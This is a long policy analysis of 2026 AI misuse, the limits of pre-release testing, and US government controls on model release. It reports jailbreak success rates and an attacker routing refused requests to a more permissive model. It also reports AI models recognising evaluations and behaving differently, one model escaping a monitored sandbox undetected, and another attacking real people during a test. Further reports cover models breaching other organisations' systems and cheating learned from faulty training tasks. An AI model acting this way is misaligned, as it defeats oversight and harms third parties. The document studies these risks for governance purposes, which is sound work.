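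But it also means that holding back the most capable model for a few weeks would not have prevented any of these attacks. Stricter customer checks would have stopped some of them, but not those carried out with access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The activist used stolen keys for a month.

### Biology

Biological misuse could do far more harm than data theft, but there is much less evidence about it. Anthropic's report describes no biological attack. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a separate question from whether anyone has used a model to do so.

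Uplift studies are the most informative kind of controlled test. Anthropic says its evaluations found that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance about its current models, though this doesn't show that they could provide such help.

On the second question, Anthropic offers five cases of scientists in countries where it doesn't sell its models. Their work on viruses and toxins could lead to vaccines and medicines, or to more dangerous agents. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. Some of them hid their location or the nature of their work, but a researcher might do that just to get access to a good model.

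The safeguards worked unevenly. In a case involving bird flu, they restricted the researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The safeguards did not block this work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its five cases are not evidence of an imminent threat, and that seems right. But they show how hard it is to infer scientists' purposes from their questions, which is why Anthropic now thinks the most advanced biological abilities should go only to users it has vetted.

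### How open weights change the answer

All these cases came to light because a company could see its customers' requests, which the developer of an open-weight model can't. A shortage of documented attacks using open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

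Companies can't perfectly control hosted models either. The operator of a platform that secretly gave virologists access to Claude returned within days of being banned. He had also built a system that sent requests to a more permissive model when Claude refused them. One company's refusal does little good if another model will answer, and if that model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it.

Chinese open-weight models have also often had weaker safeguards. NIST found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. It also found that agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

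The newest comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found more mixed results. It tested each model on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Even with the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks and didn't state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

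Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but that attackers with little skill could trick it 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked without changes.

Even these results understate how easily open-weight models can be misused. CAISI calls its figures a lower bound because it tested only whether prompts could get past a model's refusals, and anyone who runs the model themselves can remove those refusals altogether. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, makes a similar point about safeguards that depend on the developer.

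The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on its abilities. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the two institutes' simulated company network, and they concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Criminals with stolen keys could already use stronger closed models, so K3 adds most for people who lack such keys, want to retrain a model, or want to keep their work secret. It also helps defenders.

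Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can also copy a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

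Anthropic also reports that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers tried to collect answers to hacking challenges from Anthropic's Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and collected them from another American lab's best model instead. Those answers may help explain why GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking. If Anthropic is right, restricting what a closed model will do can also limit what the next open model learns, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so.

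### What a short test can show

An evaluator with a few days can run automated benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and compare the results with older models. This is enough to spot a large jump in ability, but not to show that a model can't do something.

A model that completes an attack in 10% of attempts, as K3 did, would fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. Even ten failures out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can also try more often than the tester did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

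A model can also fail a test because the tester used it badly or let it process too few tokens. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a particular prompt from its developer. The institutes let K3 process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated network, but an attacker could pay for more.

The results of safeguard tests depend just as heavily on the testers' effort. When Britain's AI Security Institute looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which get round a model's rules in general, the time it needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute still bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but a team that stopped after an hour might have reported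 that the newer model was secure.

Many published tests are even less demanding. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It asked each question only once, without a jailbreak. It describes its results as a lower bound because an ordinary user would keep asking after a refusal.

Tests can exaggerate danger too. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. Models may also raise their scores by cheating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a monitor the institute built to detect cheating, but warns that it may miss some cases. A comparison between models that took the same test under the same conditions is therefore more informative than a single score.

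### How abilities change after release

Before release, testers usually examine a model with a fixed set of tools. Users then spend months finding out what else it can do. They connect it to other software, give it a memory that lasts between sessions and divide work among many copies.

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report ran a system that searched for security flaws day and night, even while the group was away. One part of the system found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A pre-release test might show that a model can find one such flaw, but it wouldn't necessarily show what a patient team could build around that model. Tests by UK AISI and CAISI come closer to showing this because they measure whole attacks as well as separate skills.

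People can also spread a dangerous project across many harmless-looking requests. The group in Yemen divided its rocket work among separate sessions and hid what the software was for. A Russian buyer used Claude to evade export controls through requests for quotes and supplier searches that each looked normal. Red-teamers who study one conversation at a time will probably miss projects like these.

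Further training changes a model more deeply. The developer of a hosted model can control who retrains it and can test the result. With open weights, anyone can retrain the model without telling anyone, so an attacker may use a version that no evaluator has seen. Testers can prepare for this by removing the safeguards themselves and retraining the model on dangerous tasks, but CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place when it assessed GLM-5.2.

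### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests depend on the model acting as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may act differently.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10% chance of behaving badly in real use, and that a test would expose 80% of such models if they didn't recognise it as a test. If none of them recognised it, a clean result would lower the chance of bad behaviour to about 2%. If they recognised it 96% of the time and always behaved well when they did, a clean result would lower the chance only to 9.7%.

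In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described what the institute had learned from testing models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

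A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither proves that it changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring such a change. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers would need that estimate to decide how far to trust the audit.

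Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged in August that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed, and that they might have stronger hidden abilities. The technology news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the newer models they tested, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

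Testers have been able to partly address this problem by reading a model's written reasoning, because a model that planned to deceive them might write the plan down. This is becoming less reliable. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the institute's tests managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

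In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. One of the institute's experiments tested whether models could escape a weakly protected simulated computer while a monitoring program watched their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

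Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence, even if the model says it thinks the test is fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of UK AISI's evaluations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test is less informative, since the model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

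### Tests that were hurried or late

The clearest case of a test that was too short is the one-day check of Mythos Preview, which missed the model's worst behaviour. The model was still inside the company, so Anthropic could watch it and restrict what it did.

Findings about open-weight models can arrive too late to be of much use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI's assessment is dated July 8. By then anyone could have downloaded the model, so it was too late to stop the release, though defenders could still use the finding that the model would help build attacks.

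UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 sooner, a week after Moonshot began offering the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. They had enough time to find that the safeguards didn't prevent attacks, but they had no power over Moonshot, which published the weights anyway. Moonshot later reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, but there is no evidence on whether it did so because of the assessment.

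DeepSeek V4 Pro had a simpler problem, which was that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked. Trying that jailbreak before release would have taken very little time. Developers need to run obvious tests like this one and fix what they find, however many weeks they spend on testing.

Testers can also lack a secure environment for dangerous tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after Mythos 5's attack on real people and did not resume most of its work until around October 1. OpenAI had tested Astra extensively before releasing it to the public on September 3, but UK AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, couldn't run its riskiest hacking tests at the time.

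The institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. This makes testing safer but may also make it less realistic. The institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

### What testing before release catches and misses

Pre-release tests work best for abilities with a clear measure of success, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. They can show that a model is far better than anything attackers already have, but they can't prove that it is harmless. They are also good at finding weak safeguards, provided that testers attack the model as a criminal would instead of only making direct requests.

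Misuse is harder to test for in biology. Tests can show that a model knows too little to help, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Once a model knows enough to help, tests leave a lot of uncertainty about what someone could achieve with it in a laboratory, and they don't show who would try.

Tests before release would catch very little of the fraud and propaganda in the 2026 reports, because writing a friendly message or a news story isn't a dangerous ability. Much of the hacking is similar. The harm came from speed, scale and the users' intentions. A company can see these more easily after release, when it can watch for thousands of linked accounts or an unusual pattern of requests.

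Behavioural tests can reveal that a model behaves badly, but passing them is becoming weaker evidence that it behaves well. More testing time helps only if testers use it to build situations that the model can't distinguish from real work, or to find evidence in the model's internal activity.

In the earlier calculation of whether a month's delay is worthwhile, d was the chance that another month of tests would find a hidden danger. That chance is probably high for hacking skill and close to zero for a network of fake dating profiles. A month of testing is therefore most valuable before a developer publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking ability, since nobody can monitor how people use it afterwards. It is much less valuable for a hosted model whose main misuse is scams, where the company would do more good by spending the same money on catching scammers.

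## Restricting release while development continues

A company can keep training new models while limiting who may use finished ones. While access is limited, it can run more tests, improve safeguards or help others repair systems a model could attack. Developers have voluntarily limited releases since 2019. In June 2026 the US government began pressing them to do so, and it forced one of them to withdraw two models.

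### Four kinds of restriction

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Fear that people will misuse the full model | The developer | Months | Someone else publishes an equivalent |
| Trusted access | A dangerous ability, usually hacking, that also helps defenders | The developer, since June 2026 sometimes with officials | Weeks to months | A partner misuses the model, or defenders outside the group fall behind |
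| Government access before release | A model that may pass a classified hacking threshold | The developer chooses to take part, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the threshold | Up to 30 days | Testers miss the danger, or a developer declines |
| Export-control order | A finding that foreigners' access threatens national security | The Commerce Department | Until the department withdraws it | Honest users lose the model too, or a court finds that the department lacked the power |

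OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of the same size, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay worked, or that the danger was small from the start.

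Trusted access suits hacking capabilities better, because the same ability that helps an attacker break into a system helps its owner repair it. Export controls are the least precise of the four. Governments designed them to keep weapons technology out of foreign hands, not for a product that hundreds of millions of people use through a website.

### How long withholding protects

Withholding a model protects people only until someone offers an equally capable one without effective safeguards. That might be an open-weight model, a hosted model with weak safeguards or a stolen copy. A rival's closed model doesn't end the protection as long as its safeguards hold.

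Defenders need time to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. If an uncontrolled equivalent appears before they finish, they are exposed until they do. If they need four months and the equivalent appears after six, they finish two months before it appears. If it appears after three, attackers have a month in which they can use unrepaired flaws.

Even then, the delay was worthwhile. If defenders work at a steady rate, they will have repaired three quarters of the flaws by the end of the third month, and they can repair the worst ones first.

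Defenders can't begin repairs until they have the model. If only government testers have it for the first month, the exposure becomes 1 + R − E. If repairs take four months and an equivalent model appears after four months, defenders are exposed for one month instead of none. The government can repair its own systems during the first month, but everyone else has to wait.

R also varies a lot between organisations. A browser updates itself within days, while a small hospital may run old software for years, so no realistic delay will protect every organisation. Each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts organisations that are slow to install it in more danger than before.

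### Project Glasswing

The best-documented case of trusted access is Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on April 7, reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have found the same flaws before the makers had repaired them. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach this level soon, so it wanted defenders to start work at once.

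One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The software's developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that had not been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets the company prove later that it knew the details.

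Eleven organisations joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain important software, promised up to $100 million of free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

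By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 per partner. Each flaw remains open to attack until someone repairs it. The clearest evidence of repairs comes from Firefox, whose developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. It is much less clear how many of the 10,000 flaws other developers have repaired.

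On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a request that narrowly got past one would still be unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

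The public therefore had a successor to Mythos Preview, without its strongest hacking abilities, nine weeks after the April announcement. Security professionals waited longer for a regular way to get access. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, for which qualifying professionals can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

The first uncontrolled equivalent was arguably GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that can build complete attacks by itself. Its developer published the weights around August 28, so E was just under five months for the partners who had Mythos Preview in April and just under three for the organisations that joined in June. If repairs take four months, the first group finished in time and the second was exposed for about a month, which shows how much it matters to include defenders early. These dates probably make the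 programme look slightly worse than it was, because GLM-5.3 seems less reliable than Mythos Preview and the June group also benefited from repairs to shared software such as Linux.

### The CAISI agreements and the executive order

In April, Anthropic alone decided who could have its model. The government's first step was to ask for earlier access. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models for security tests before deploying them, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Within a week, the department had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

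In June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out a new executive order, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8, so the pause was either short or didn't cover foreign models.

President Trump had signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with these steps:

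1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get the model early, to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

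An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A White House spokeswoman quoted by IAPP called the final version a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also come before trusted access, so they use up time that defenders could spend on repairs.

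Section 3 of the order, which creates the procedure, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

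### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing to have the government's AI rules made public.

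The department acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

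If that is right, E for the reported technique was zero, because withdrawing Fable 5 only denied attackers what they could already get elsewhere. The government might still have worried that a variation on the technique would unlock abilities unique to Fable 5, and the letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic was also judging the safety of its own product, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

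The episode also suggests that testing before release may not settle the matter. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but a narrow one was enough to get the model taken down.

On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a review of the models' current "diversion risks" (the risk that they would reach the wrong users), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

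Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

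The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although Anthropic's other models remained available. On June 30 the company was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign partners, many of whose systems presumably run the same software as American ones.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

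Until then, the June 12 order could be seen as an isolated response to one report about one company. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took GPT-5.6 to show that Anthropic was not a special case. But OpenAI received a request before launch and kept its partners, whereas Anthropic received an order after launch and lost all its users. OpenAI also already knew what had happened to Anthropic when it agreed to the request.

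### The framework that nobody has published

The executive order set a deadline of August 1. On August 3 an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished, and the next day the White House showed it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it.

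Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a highly secure environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

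高 reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary jointly lead the review, with nobody in overall charge. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it assessed models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

A related body has been only slightly more open. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and decide which to repair first. If it works, it should shorten R, which is as useful as lengthening E. But the White House named no participants. The programme also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information, which Congress has had to keep extending for short periods.

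Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its list of them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31.
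- Another seven-page document is a draft of the executive order from May. The government identified it as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". One of the exemptions it relies on covers only classified information, yet in August an official who defended keeping the framework private acknowledged that it was unclassified. Either someone has classified it since or the two positions conflict. No court is known to have ruled on the refusal. The messages show that the government was still clearing partners in mid-September, so the system continued well after the June emergency.

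### The security case and the charge of licensing

The administration had good reasons to worry. Mythos Preview had shown that a model could find serious flaws in almost any software, and public reports suggested that the Amazon technique gave access to such abilities in a product anyone could buy. Foreign intelligence services were likely to want them. Because access to a model is easy to restore, restricting it first and investigating afterwards was defensible for a few days. Such a restriction is much harder to defend once a comparison with older models, which takes hours or days, shows that they can do the same thing.

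*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private orders to individual companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and one of the system's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

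Critics from across the political spectrum say the result amounts to licensing. Within weeks of the order, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed set to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and applied only after release.

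The description fits GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched widely when they approved. The executive order sets no penalty for declining such a request, but after June 12 no company could assume that declining was safe. A normal licensing system would also have a published standard and a written decision that the applicant could challenge.

Two of the Center for American Progress's charges go too far. It says the administration is punishing companies that don't comply with its requests. Anthropic had refused some of the Defense Department's terms for military use earlier in the year, but it had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no public evidence that it had refused any request about that model's release. The think tank also says the June 12 letter contradicts the executive order. The letter certainly contradicted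 the order's spirit, but the disclaimer limits only the voluntary procedure, and the letter relied on a different law.

### Legal basis and appeal

That law is the main weakness of the June 12 action. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the department's two grounds for the action. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

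Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and customers use Fable 5 remotely. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. The rule also covers only military intelligence in certain countries, which makes it a strange basis for cutting off all foreigners, including Canadians.

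A company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so a court may never decide the question. Such challenges are difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law for contesting agency actions. The executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In practice, Anthropic's only recourse was to negotiate with the department that had issued the letter.

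As long as the framework stays voluntary, its legal basis is less of a problem, because companies may show their models to whomever they like. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't give them powers over companies that Congress hasn't granted. To enforce the framework, officials would need another law, and the export rules are a weak basis for that. The bills now before Congress would provide a proper one.

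### Thresholds and time limits

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the hacking threshold secret. A published test would show adversaries which abilities the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The order partly offsets the secrecy by letting developers ask whether a model qualifies. The government could also publish how long a review takes, who conducts it and what happens afterwards without revealing the test questions.

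In June there seems to have been no threshold at all for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic warned that a narrow jailbreak can't be enough, because every model on the market has some. That seems right, given that Britain's AI Security Institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

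- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools don't?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. Companies shouldn't have final authority over a scale used to decide when their own products come off the market, but even an imperfect scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

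The time limits work less well in practice than they do on paper. An American lead of several months would survive a 30-day delay, and both of the June restrictions ended in less than 30 days. But neither had a fixed end date. An export-control letter stays in force until the department withdraws it, and OpenAI could tell its customers only that it hoped for wider access within weeks. The 30-day limit also applies to the government's access before trusted partners receive a model, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it.

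### Equal treatment

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the government ordered one model off the market for a capability that several models still on sale also had, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some critics suspect retaliation, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after the two fell out over military use. The restriction on GPT-5.6 weakens that theory, since OpenAI was on good terms with the department, but doesn't rule it out, because the government treated OpenAI much more gently. The government could have answered the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

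The choice of trusted partners raises similar doubts. Early access to the best model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and the public doesn't know who has it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party access before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened. The government says it drew the partners from customer lists that the developers submitted, so the companies probably propose most of the names. But outsiders can't check whether officials removed any names, or why.

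Smaller companies complain instead that the rules are hidden from them. It makes sense not to test models that are far from the frontier, but much less sense to hide the rules from the companies that build them, since one of those companies may reach the threshold next year and will need to plan for it.

The framework's largest inequality is between closed and open-weight models, because it exempts the open ones. The exemption pleases companies that favour open models, such as Nvidia and Meta, and avoids a fight over Chinese models, whose release Washington couldn't stop anyway. But a month of testing is most useful for open-weight models. An American company could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without showing it to the government first, which would end the protection that withholding the closed models was meant to provide.

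## Risks that arise before release

Testing periods, trusted access and government reviews all rest on the assumption that a new model is safe while it stays inside the company that developed it. That period can be long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can be more dangerous in this period than after its release. It is usually the company's most capable model, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product, and few outsiders have examined it.

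An under-evaluated model can do harm while still inside the company. Someone may steal it, or it may misbehave during a test or while doing the company's work. It may also help build more dangerous models faster than researchers can make them safe. Whoever controls it can also do things that nobody else can.

### Theft

A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's machines whether or not the public can use the model, so withholding it does little to prevent theft of the weights. Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Withholding does prevent distillation, which requires access to the model's outputs.

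A theft does more damage if nobody else has the model. If a foreign intelligence service had copied Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could have spent weeks looking for flaws in browsers and operating systems before most of their maintainers knew such a model existed. By May, many maintainers were already using the same model to make repairs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tried to reduce this risk. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met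 their security targets by early summer.

These were sensible steps, but they began after staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than a month. Under a rule that required stronger security before internal use, and not just before release, they would have come first.

### Misbehaviour in tests and training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face's systems mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

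The tests themselves contributed to the problem, because testers often weaken a model's safeguards and may run the same hacking exercise thousands of times. Anthropic says such exercises favour models that persist and find creative ways round obstacles, behaviour that can also lead a model into systems it shouldn't access. More testing before release can therefore increase the risk before release, unless testers contain the model well. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. It has since paused its hacking tests and resumed them with a monitor that can block an action and end the test.

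Some of the causes arise earlier, during training, when a badly built reinforcement learning task can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was adding tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks.

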